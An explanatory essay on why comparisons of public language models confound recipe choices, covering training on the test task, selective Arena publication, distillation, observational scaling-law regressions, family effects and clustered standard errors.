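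Researchers who don't know U can still calculate how unbalanced it would have to be to explain their result. If γ is 3, a difference of about 4.7 percentage points in instruction data would produce the whole 14-point gap even if the layer had no effect. Whether a difference that large is plausible depends on how developers build their datasets, and outsiders can sometimes make a reasonable guess.

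### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) is the most thorough study of this kind of confounding. It defines *training on the test task* as any use of knowledge about an evaluation task during training. This differs from *contamination*, where the test questions get into the training data. If a test is multiple-choice, a model trained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions has trained on the test task, even if none of those questions came from the test.

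Developers prepare models for benchmark tasks during pretraining in several ways. The Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo teams put instruction data into pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their data mixes by comparing benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which a small classifier scores pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and the default is to keep only the top 10% of tokens. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that comparisons have to take them into account.

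"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a school mathematics test. It estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this formula, Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion, used about 8.4 × 10²³. The two models performed about equally well, although one is almost nine times the size of the other, so comparing models by size alone would have been misleading.

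The researchers then split the models at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention these practices, and fitted the regression

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is now accuracy, C is compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until compute passes a threshold, c, and then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, and ε is noise. The main coefficient, θ, is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. Its estimate is 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

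Next, they fine-tuned every model for three epochs on the same task data. This was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained far more than the newer ones, and the gap between them shrank to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

The comparison was repeated with 36 instruct and chat models, and the base models were also tested on five harder benchmarks. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points, with the gaps after fine-tuning shown as absolute values.

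| Models and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Base, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Instruct, MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Instruct, GSM8K | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| Base, GPQA (hard science questions) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Base, MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Base, BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Base, MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Base, MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gap remained statistically significant on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5, possibly because the fine-tuning data didn't match these tests well. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the gap after fine-tuning fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

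The newest models in the study date from June 2024, so the sizes of these gaps may not apply to current models, but the method and the problem it addresses still apply.

### Creating the gap on purpose

If task training explains the gap, giving it to copies of older models should make them outscore the originals by a similar amount. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with the models from before November 2023. The fine-tuned copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the real gaps of 7.3 and 19.1. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals further on the task data reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

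Another experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) are usually run as *cloze* tests. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. In MMLU's format, the prompt lists the options and the model has to pick a letter.

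| Gap between newer and older models | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Multiple-choice format | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Multiple-choice, after fine-tuning | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The questions were the same in both formats, so newer models were mainly better at picking letters. MMLU results fit this pattern, with a gap of only 0.8 points between newer and older models when the test was run in cloze format. This is good evidence that contamination was not the main cause. A model that had memorised the answers should do better in the cloze format too, and the gap on ARC and HellaSwag appeared only with lettered choices, which those tests don't normally use.

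The evidence on mathematics is weaker because there is no equivalent change of format for GSM8K. A model fine-tuned on 600,000 mathematics problems probably learns some mathematics as well as the style of the test. The gap could therefore vanish even if newer models had learned to reason better in pretraining, because older models could learn the same skill from the fine-tuning data.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also set out their assumptions as a causal graph. Release date affects compute and task training, compute may affect task training, and all three affect accuracy. They fine-tune every model on the same data, aiming to bring them all to the same level of task training. This requires enough fine-tuning that earlier differences in task training stop mattering. Their main evidence that they fine-tuned enough is that the older models caught up, which is also the result they are trying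 to explain.

They use this graph to split the advantage of newer models into a part that runs through task training and a remainder. The first part was 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The remainder was −0.4 on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is compatible with a true remainder of up to about 6 points in either direction. Task training very likely explains most of the gap, but the data can't rule out a moderate contribution from better architectures or other improvements.

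### What happens to the ranking of families

The same adjustment changes how families compare. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three families that probably differ a lot in task training. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, which is unlikely to contain much task data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web text, and the Qwen team deliberately included instruction data when pretraining Qwen 1.5. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 outperformed the other two at any given level of compute, and no Pythia model did better than chance. After fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

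More compute improved the Pythia models, but the test format hid the improvement, so someone with only the original scores might conclude that compute had not helped at all. Among the older models, MMLU scores first rose above chance at about 10²² operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. Once the models had been trained on 64,000 examples, scores first rose above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of Pythia 410M.

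Across all 56 models, fine-tuning changed a model's rank on MMLU by 4.8 places on average and by 16 at most. Models released since November 2023 had raised the best accuracy available at each level of compute, but this improvement was about a sixth as large after fine-tuning.

Splitting the models by training language gives a similar result. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese text beat models trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, but the gap became small and insignificant once all the models had trained on the same task data. A researcher who saw only the first gap could easily pick the wrong cause and conclude that bilingual data improves reasoning.

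### The same preparation for every test

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters per model. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then tested each one on other questions from the same benchmark.

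They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then agree on which models are better. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (unrelated to the treatment effect), which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The average over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

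Fine-tuning might create this agreement artificially. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model, before any fine-tuning, predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), which suggests that the adjusted scores reflect something the base models already had. The agreement was weaker for instruct models (τ = 0.51), as one would expect if instruction tuning makes models better at tests and worse at predicting ordinary text.

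Scale may account for much of the capability the base models already had. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70% before, and that factor rose with pretraining compute. So consistent rankings aren't necessarily good evidence that one family's recipe is better than another's at the same compute.

The choice of fine-tuning data also affects benchmark scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

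One proposed method needs almost no extra data. The model is first trained with reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded for giving whichever answer it gives most often. Accuracy varied by less than 1% depending on the first problem. To check for overfitting, the researchers trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, and the scores were very similar.

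Wang and Heckel then compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that various teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average in the published results, but the lead almost disappeared after the new procedure. They suggest that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

Their result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Several of the fine-tuned versions got their lead from reinforcement learning, and the procedure gives the base model reinforcement learning too. If the question is what reinforcement learning does, the control group has now received some of the treatment. The experiment does show that the base model could reach similar scores with very little outside supervision, which is interesting in itself. (Contamination may also have contributed to some of the original gains.)

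### Ability or adaptability

König and colleagues raise a more general objection to fine-tuning models before testing them. They argue that it threatens construct validity, because the test then measures how well a model adapts to the task rather than how pretraining affected what it can do. A family might score higher after fine-tuning because it learns quickly from new examples, even if it was worse at the task before fine-tuning.

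Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept the change for two main reasons. People rarely use base models without adapting them first, so performance after adaptation is often what matters. Also, nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task, so the practical way to make comparisons fair is to give every model the same preparation. They compare training on the test task to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare.

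Zhang and colleagues accept that they are measuring something different, which they call a model's *potential*, and recommend reporting it alongside ordinary scores. Someone choosing a base model to fine-tune should look at potential, while someone using a model as released should look at the ordinary score.

Fine-tuning models on the same data before comparing them seems right for tests of ability, but it doesn't work as well for behaviour. Suppose researchers want to know why one family is more sycophantic than another. Fine-tuning both on the same conversations about disagreement with users would overwrite the behaviour they meant to explain. For sycophancy, the relevant question is usually how the released model treats its users, not how it would behave after further training.

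Fine-tuning also has practical limits. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 GPUs. In their 2024 preprint, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that suitable data can be expensive or unavailable, and that it may be hard to correct for a developer's training on private task data. Zhang and colleagues add that many newer benchmarks have no training set and some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models.

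### Published models are a selected sample

Even if two recipes differed in only one way, selective publication could still distort the comparison.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented this for Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on human votes. Users see two anonymous responses to their prompt and pick the better one. The Arena turns these votes into ratings that take the strength of each opponent into account. The researchers analysed about 2 million comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the Arena in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had 10 between January and March of that year. The researchers found no private tests by academic groups. (Many of them work at Cohere, which also competes on the Arena, as they disclose.)

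Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two copies. Each rating was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising, but a company allowed to choose would naturally publish the 1069. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

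The inflation grows with the number of attempts. Suppose that a company's versions all have a true rating of 1200 and that measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, a single version will score 1200, the best of 10 about 1215, and the best of 27 about 1220. A competitor with a true rating of 1210 and a single attempt would usually score below the best of those 27.

Researchers who download the models and run their own tests avoid this error because they take a fresh measurement, but they don't avoid selection altogether. If the versions really differ, the company will tend to release an unusually good one. A treatment effect compares averages, whereas researchers testing public models may be comparing one company's best run out of many with another's only run. The model on the leaderboard may also differ from the public one, since Singh and colleagues point out that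 the Arena did not guarantee a match.

Selection can also make an effect look smaller. Suppose a new method adds 5 points to a model's score, clean data adds another 5, and half the models have clean data, whether or not they use the method. A model with neither scores 0. If developers release only models that score at least 5, every released model without the method has clean data and scores 5. Released models with the method score 5 or 10, an average of 7.5. The method appears to add 2.5 points, half its real effect, because the models that scored 0 are missing from the comparison.

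Private testing also gives companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When they fine-tuned models with the amount of training held fixed, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This is another case of training on the test task, and the companies with the most access to the Arena had the most opportunity to do it.

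### Models that learn from other models

Distillation (training on another model's outputs) violates the no-interference condition. The size of the resulting bias depends on how much of the treatment's effect reaches the control.

Suppose company A adopts a preference dataset that makes its assistant 10 points more sycophantic. Company B doesn't use the dataset, so researchers use its model as the untreated control. But B trained its model on answers from A's assistant, and the model picked up 4 points of sycophancy from them. Comparing the two models then gives an effect of 6 points instead of 10. In general, if the control picks up a share λ of the true effect τ, the observed difference is (1 − λ)τ. When λ = 1, the observed difference is zero, however large the true effect is.

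DeepSeek's R1-Distill models show that this kind of transfer can be substantial. DeepSeek made them by training other companies' models on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. Wang and Heckel included versions built on Qwen2.5-Math in their comparison. Most of the fine-tuned models lost their advantage over the base once every model had the same preparation, but the R1-Distill models kept a consistent lead. The researchers take this as a sign that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning itself. Some of the lead could also come from differences in the amount of training data, which their comparison did not hold fixed. Either way, a study that classified these models as Qwen because of their architecture would credit Qwen's recipe with abilities that came partly from DeepSeek's.

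To correct for λ in an ordinary comparison, researchers would need to know whose outputs each developer had used, how much of them, and how strongly the behaviour in question carries over. Recent models will usually have had more exposure, deliberate or accidental, to other models' text than older ones, so this exposure also changes with release date.

Distillation also reduces how much evidence a set of families provides. If the average correlation between pairs of families is ρ, n families carry about as much information about an average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 families and a correlation of 0.2, that is about four. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues calculated standard errors that allow for correlation between models in the same family. This is better than treating all 56 models as independent, but it still assumes that the families are independent. If several developers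 distilled from the same teacher model, the true uncertainty is larger.

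## Can regression across many public models isolate one part of a recipe?

Two families usually differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered. With dozens of families, researchers can try to separate the differences statistically. They build a table in which each released model is a row. The columns hold documented features of its recipe, such as its size, the number of training tokens and the share of code in the data. One more column holds its benchmark score. *Regression* then finds the coefficients that best fit an equation such as

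Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + ε

Y is the score, each X is a feature, and ε is the part of the score that the features don't explain. If X₁ is the percentage of code, β₁ is the average difference in score associated with one more percentage point of code, among models that match on every other feature in the table. β₁ equals the treatment effect only if the table includes every confounder and the equation has the right form.

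In practice, the table has too few rows for the number of possible columns. König and colleagues point out that the data mix alone can have thousands of components, but that few training runs are fully documented. Researchers therefore have to leave out most of the recipe or compress it into a few numbers.

### Observational scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers normally fit one by training models of many sizes with the same recipe. Public families usually come in only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable fit. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore combines about 100 public models from many families. Its main analysis uses 77 base models from 21 families.

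They began by reducing eight benchmarks to a few underlying capabilities. *Principal component analysis* replaces correlated columns with a small number of weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The first is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. In symbols,

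B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m

where B_im is the result of model m on benchmark i, S_m is the list of the model's three capabilities, and γ_i holds the weights of that benchmark.

The next equation links capabilities to training compute, C:

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

Each model family f has its own slope, θ_f, and intercept, ν_f, which together describe how efficiently its recipe turns compute into capability. Within families, a linear function of log compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first capability.

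The last equation predicts the error rate E_m on some harder task:

σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The coefficients β and α are the same for every family, so two models with equal capabilities should do equally well on the task, whatever their recipes.

Ruan and colleagues fitted these equations to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and tested them on 30 models with more. The tests included four tasks on which earlier researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, meaning sudden jumps in performance as models grow. With this many models, the jumps were smooth S-curves. Predicting from the capabilities was much more accurate than predicting from compute alone. The method also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents from the results of weaker models, and how much larger models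 would gain from writing out their reasoning. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and that September they found that the formulas still predicted results well for 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

This is strong evidence that the formulas predict well, but they contain almost no information about recipes. The terms θ_f and ν_f combine the effects of architecture, data and everything else apart from compute. Suppose a model trained with 10²² operations performs like a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³. Ruan and colleagues' method can express this as a tenfold advantage in efficiency, but it can't show whether better data or a better architecture produced it. They say the approach is mainly suited to studying what happens after pretraining.

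They also describe programming ability as driving agent performance, because the coding benchmark gets a large weight in predicting it. The weight shows only that coding scores help predict agent scores. Adding code to the training data might or might not produce a better agent.

### Separating a family's efficiency from its size

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, put the differences between families into a single term. For model i in family l, they write

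θ_i = α_l + βx_i

where θ_i is the model's level of a skill. The *latent variable* α_l is the family's general advantage or disadvantage in that skill, which nobody observes directly. The features x_i are the logarithm of the model's size, the logarithm of its training tokens, and the product of the two. An S-shaped curve then turns skills into expected benchmark scores, starting from the score a model would get by guessing.

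Ruan and colleagues gave every family its own slope, while Cai and colleagues assumed that all families share the same slopes and differ only in α_l. This assumption left far fewer numbers to estimate and allowed them to calculate standard errors and ranges that should contain a new model's score 95% of the time. Nearly all the scores of the models they held back fell inside these ranges, although the data used for fitting included smaller models from the same families.

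They used 285 models and 12 benchmarks and settled on four skills, each tied to one benchmark. These are the estimated slopes, with standard errors in brackets:

| Skill (benchmark) | Log size | Log training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) |
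| Logic and language (BBH) | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) |

Performance on mathematics seems to depend mostly on the amount of training data, and performance on common sense on model size. But the 285 models belong to 170 families, because Cai and colleagues count a fine-tuned version as a separate family from its base. With only about 1.7 models per family, the slopes must come largely from comparisons between families. The method assumes that a family's advantage, α_l, is unrelated to how many tokens its developer used. If newer families have both more tokens and more mathematical data, the slope for tokens will include some of the effect of the mathematical data.

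Cai and colleagues then use the slopes to recommend how to allocate a fixed amount of compute. For about 4 × 10²¹ operations, they recommend a model with 70 million parameters trained on 9.5 trillion tokens for mathematics, and one with 4.5 billion parameters trained on 150 billion tokens for common sense. It seems unlikely that such a small model is the best use of that compute for mathematics. The calculation limits size and tokens separately to their ranges in the data, so it can recommend combinations far from any that developers have tried. The slopes also have to be causal for the recommendations to be valid, which isn't necessary for prediction.

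### Adding the data mix to the table

Neither study includes the composition of the training data, which is often what researchers most want to know about. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to add it in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. They collected 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and coded features of their architecture and training data from papers and configuration files. The architectural features include the number of layers, the type of attention and how the model encodes word order. The data features include the number of tokens, the share of English, and the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing.

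Many developers had not disclosed those shares, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from the models' own output. A base model given only a start-of-text marker writes text resembling its training data. They generated 5,000 to 10,000 such texts per model and had a language model sort them by type. On 300 real pretraining documents, the language model's labels agreed well with a human annotator's (Cohen's κ of 0.746, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The estimated share of web text correlated at 0.916 with the true share.

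That correlation is high, but it leaves about 16% of the variation in one measure unexplained by the other (1 − 0.916² ≈ 0.16). If the errors are random, a coefficient on the estimated share will be about 16% too small. If the share is a confounder, adjusting for the estimate will remove only part of the confounding. The researchers were also able to test the method only on models whose training data is known. It may work less well for other models, for example if their developers ended pretraining on material that changed what the models write without a prompt.

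Liu and colleagues then predicted scores with *gradient-boosted trees*, which combine many small decision trees and don't assume that effects are linear. They fitted the trees on two-thirds of the models and tested them on the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been the test set once. The table gives the average error in percentage points on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Size and tokens only | All selected features |
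|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (predicting a missing word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU (many subjects, five examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The extra features reduced the error by 3% to 28% across all the benchmarks. This is a real improvement, but on most benchmarks size and tokens alone already provided most of the predictive power. The p-values, as low as about 10⁻²², come from repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds on the same 92 models, so they show that the improvement doesn't depend on the seed, but not that it would hold for new families.

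To see which features mattered, the researchers calculated *Shapley values*, which divide each prediction among the features that went into it. Models with more code in their data did better on programming and worse on several language tests, and a code share of 15–25% seemed the best compromise. Models whose output looked more like web text did worse on TruthfulQA. Architectural features unrelated to size had little influence.

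Liu and colleagues tested two of these findings by training 460-million-parameter models on different data mixes. They stopped each run after 10 billion tokens and measured loss (prediction error), because models this small score too poorly for accuracy to be informative. The runs mostly agreed with the regression. About 8% code was best for language alone, and 15–25% was best for language and programming together. The agreement was weaker for web text, where the model with 50% web text had a slightly lower loss on TruthfulQA than the one with 30%.

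The causal evidence comes from the retraining, where the researchers set the data mix themselves, but it covers only very small models early in training. With a fixed number of tokens, adding code means removing other data, so the effect of code depends partly on what it replaces.

Liu and colleagues also checked for publication bias, because developers are more likely to release an architecture that did well. After they corrected for noisy results that look large by chance, three popular architectural choices were each associated with gains of about 1.5 to 3.4 points. The correction can't account for models that nobody released. The estimates adjust only for size and tokens, so other improvements that arrived at about the same time could explain the gains. Liu and colleagues state that causal claims would need experiments.

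### How a good prediction can rest on the wrong cause

In an invented example, every family released in 2022 has 5% code in its data and scores 45, and every family released in 2024 has 20% code and scores 60. One equation adds 1 point for each percentage point of code and nothing for the year. Another adds 7.5 points for each year and nothing for code. Both fit perfectly, and both correctly predict that the next 2024 family with 20% code will score 60. But for a 2024 family with 5% code, the first predicts 45 and the second predicts 60. A developer deciding how much code to use needs that prediction, and the data can't show which equation is right because code share and release year always change together.

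Testing on held-out models doesn't solve this problem, because those models come from the same population, where code and year are still correlated. Ruan and colleagues' advance predictions are a harder test, since the old patterns might not have held for newer models. But even in that test, nobody had changed one part of a recipe while keeping the rest the same.

Some features of a model predict its benchmark scores without causing them. Liu and colleagues found that base models which produced more question words when writing freely tended to do better on ARC Challenge, a test of science knowledge, and Winogrande, a test of common sense. Making a model write "what" and "why" more often would presumably not improve its scores. The words probably reflect training data that contained many questions and answers.

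A formula can predict well even when its coefficients are wrong. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected training records for 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted a scaling law to each family. The coefficients often differed dramatically between families. Yet when the researchers took the coefficients for size from another study and estimated only the rest, many predictions remained accurate. For OLMo, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. For OPT, an older family from Meta, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 15% to 37%. An accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a coefficient correctly describes even one family, let alone that it measures a causal effect.

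### When a hundred models count as twelve

Models from the same family tend to have similar scores because they share data, architecture and much else. Ordinary regression treats them as independent, which makes its results look more certain than they are. The formula that gave the effective number of independent families also works for models within families. If n models fall into families of m models each, and the correlation between models in the same family is ρ, it becomes

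n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the denominator the *design effect*. For 100 models in 10 families with a correlation of 0.8, it is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 100 models carry about as much information as 12.2 independent ones. Doubling each family to 20 models raises that number only to 12.3, and adding more models from the same families can never raise it above 10 / 0.8 = 12.5. If the original 100 models were spread evenly over 50 families, they would count as about 56 independent models.

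Suppose five of the ten families use a new type of attention layer, their models score 5 points higher on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Treating all 100 models as independent gives the difference a standard error of 2 points, so it looks statistically significant. The correct standard error is √8.2 times as large, or 5.7 points, so a difference of 5 points could easily be chance.

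This calculation applies to features that a whole family shares, such as the data mix or the type of layer. Size varies within families, so a second model from the same family can add a lot of information about the effect of size.

A within-family correlation of 0.8 is realistic. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 instruct models from nine families on school mathematics in 15 languages, running some of them both with and without written-out reasoning. After the study accounted for size and reasoning, the remaining differences between families had a standard deviation of 1.31 on its scale, and those between models within a family 0.73. These figures imply a correlation of 1.31² / (1.31² + 0.73²), or about 0.76. For any feature that whole families share, the 35 models therefore count as roughly 11 independent models. The study's 1.38 million graded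 answers can't make up for having only nine families.

Even weak correlations matter when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to test prompts written from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 29% of the total.

Statistical software can adjust standard errors for clustering, but the usual adjustment works poorly with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed for a 5% false positive rate has an actual rate of 8–12%. Most studies of model families have far fewer than 50 families with several models each.

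### When only one family has the feature

Better standard errors can't isolate the effect of a feature that occurs in only one family. Suppose three families use ordinary data and score 50 on average, while a fourth uses synthetic data and scores 60. The 10-point difference could come entirely from the synthetic data or entirely from something else about the fourth family. The synthetic data could also have raised the score by 15 points while another part of the recipe lowered it by 5. All three explanations fit the scores equally well, however many models the fourth family contains. This is a failure of positivity, because no family in the sample has the synthetic data without the rest of that recipe.

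Real datasets come close to this. Among the recent models in Liu and colleagues' table, the ones known for synthetic data are mainly Microsoft's Phi and Hugging Face's SmolLM. In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, Phi is unusually efficient and benefits from written-out reasoning at a smaller scale than other families. They suggest that Phi looks efficient because its compute figure leaves out the compute other models used to write its data. They may well be right, but we can't tell from one unusual family how much of its advantage comes from the content of the data and how much from the uncounted compute.

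Enevoldsen and colleagues met the same problem when they looked at families with public data. English makes up about 40% of the pretraining data for Apertus, 50% for EuroLLM and 90% for both OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. They compared how much better each family did in English than in the other languages:

| Family | English share of data | Advantage in English (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 40% | −20.7 |
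| EuroLLM | 50% | 7.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 90% | 41.7 |
| Olmo 3 | 90% | 25.0 |

More English data appears to produce a larger advantage in English. But the two OLMo generations differ by almost 17 points with the same English share, so something else in the recipe must matter a great deal. The largest Apertus model also scored only 23% in English, while the regression predicted 75%. That gap may have more to do with this particular model than with its language mix. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that language share is confounded with model family, post-training and recency, and they draw no firm conclusion.

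### What family effects can repair

A *family effect* is a separate intercept for each family in the regression. It can correct a badly wrong estimate, as in these four invented models:

| Family | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 10 billion | 40 |
| Older | 100 billion | 50 |
| Newer | 1 billion | 45 |
| Newer | 10 billion | 55 |

Within each family, a tenfold increase in size adds 10 points. A regression of score on log size that ignores family gives only 2.5 points, because the newer models are smaller and better. Giving each family its own intercept recovers the 10 points. The intercepts cancel out whatever the members of a family share, just as subtracting a base model's score from its instruct version's cancels out whatever those two models share.

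At equal size, the newer family is 15 points better. That difference combines the effects of its data, its architecture and everything else its members share, and the regression can't separate them. If every newer model and no older one has the new attention layer, that layer's effect is one of those the regression can't isolate.

Family effects can be fixed or random. *Fixed effects* can take any value, which makes it impossible to estimate the effect of a feature that never varies within a family. *Random effects* are assumed to come from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes such an estimate possible and gives it a standard error that reflects the number of families. But using them also means assuming that a family's general quality is unrelated to the features in the table. If families with the new layer also have better data, the layer's estimated effect will still include some of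 the data's benefit, so random effects correct the false precision but don't remove the confounding. Even the estimate for size is only partly protected, and in this example it would fall between 2.5 and 10.

Enevoldsen and colleagues used a design that suits their question. They chose families with a wide range of sizes and included random effects in the regression for each family and for each model within it, among others. The family effect stops a developer's many releases from counting as independent pieces of evidence. They found that each doubling of size multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.6, and that turning on reasoning roughly doubled the odds for a model of average size. Models with a reasoning switch have the same weights in both settings, so for them the comparison measures the effect of using reasoning, not the effect of reasoning training.

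The estimated effect of size is less reliable than the grid of families and sizes suggests, because developers can change other things along with size. If larger models in a family also get more tokens or more careful post-training, a family effect won't remove that difference, because it removes only what all models in the family share.

Size may also matter more in some families than in others. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested models on regional knowledge in 91 languages. Llama 3.1 scored 34.7% with 8 billion parameters and 54.5% with 70 billion, while Apertus scored 38.0% and 38.5% at the same sizes. A regression can allow for such differences by giving each family its own slope for size as well as its own intercept, but König and colleagues point out that this requires more models per family. For a family with three sizes, fitting a slope and an intercept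 leaves only one spare observation for estimating the line's uncertainty.

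## What can be learned from recipes that share a base model and from staged releases?

Regression has trouble isolating the effect of one part of a recipe because model families differ in so many ways. Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by choosing public models that share most of their training. Without training any new models, they can compare what different developers made from the same base model, or follow one model through the checkpoints its developer saved after each stage of post-training.

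### Two recipes on one base

Meta released its Llama 3.1 models in base and instruct versions, and the Allen Institute for AI then post-trained the same base models with its own recipe. That recipe, described in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), consists of SFT on about 939,000 prompts, then DPO on roughly 300,000 preference pairs, then RLVR on about 30,000 mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check. Each size of Llama 3.1 therefore has two post-trained assistants with identical pretraining.

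Let g be the base model's score, t_M the change that Meta's post-training makes to it, and t_T the change that the Tülu recipe makes. The difference between the two assistants is

(g + t_T) − (g + t_M) = t_T − t_M

The base score cancels, so researchers can avoid the difficulties of testing base models altogether.

The result compares two recipes and doesn't give the effect of either one alone. If both made Llama 10 points more sycophantic, the difference between them would be zero. The result also applies only to this base model.

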